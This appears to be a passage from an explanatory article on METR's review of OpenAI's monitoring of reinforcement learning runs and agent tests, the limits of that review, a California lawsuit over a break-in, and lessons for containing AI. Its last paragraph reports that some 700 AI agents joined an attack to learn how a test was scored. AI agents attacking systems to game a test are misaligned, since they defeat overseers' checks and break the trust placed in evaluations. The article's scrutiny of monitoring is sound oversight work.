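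OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it uses, but METR has not checked this. The company also says it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The exercise covered the monitoring system only as it stood on 21 July and earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding that system. When METR published its account on 22 October, outsiders got a careful description of the system as it had been three months before, but no independent estimate of how much the new one covered.

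The full findings went into a 61-page report for OpenAI's own researchers and security staff. Keeping the report internal is understandable because a public list of weaknesses could help someone exploit them, but it means other developers can learn only the general outline. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit gives every developer a stronger reason to prevent such failures, but it may also lead them to write less about the ones that happen.

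Most of OpenAI's changes limit what its agents can do or help people notice misbehavior. These lessons are valuable while people can still contain AI, and they may help people do so for longer. Once AI can defeat any containment, safety will depend on its goals, and the most useful lesson from July would be why 700 agents joined an attack to find out how a test was scored.
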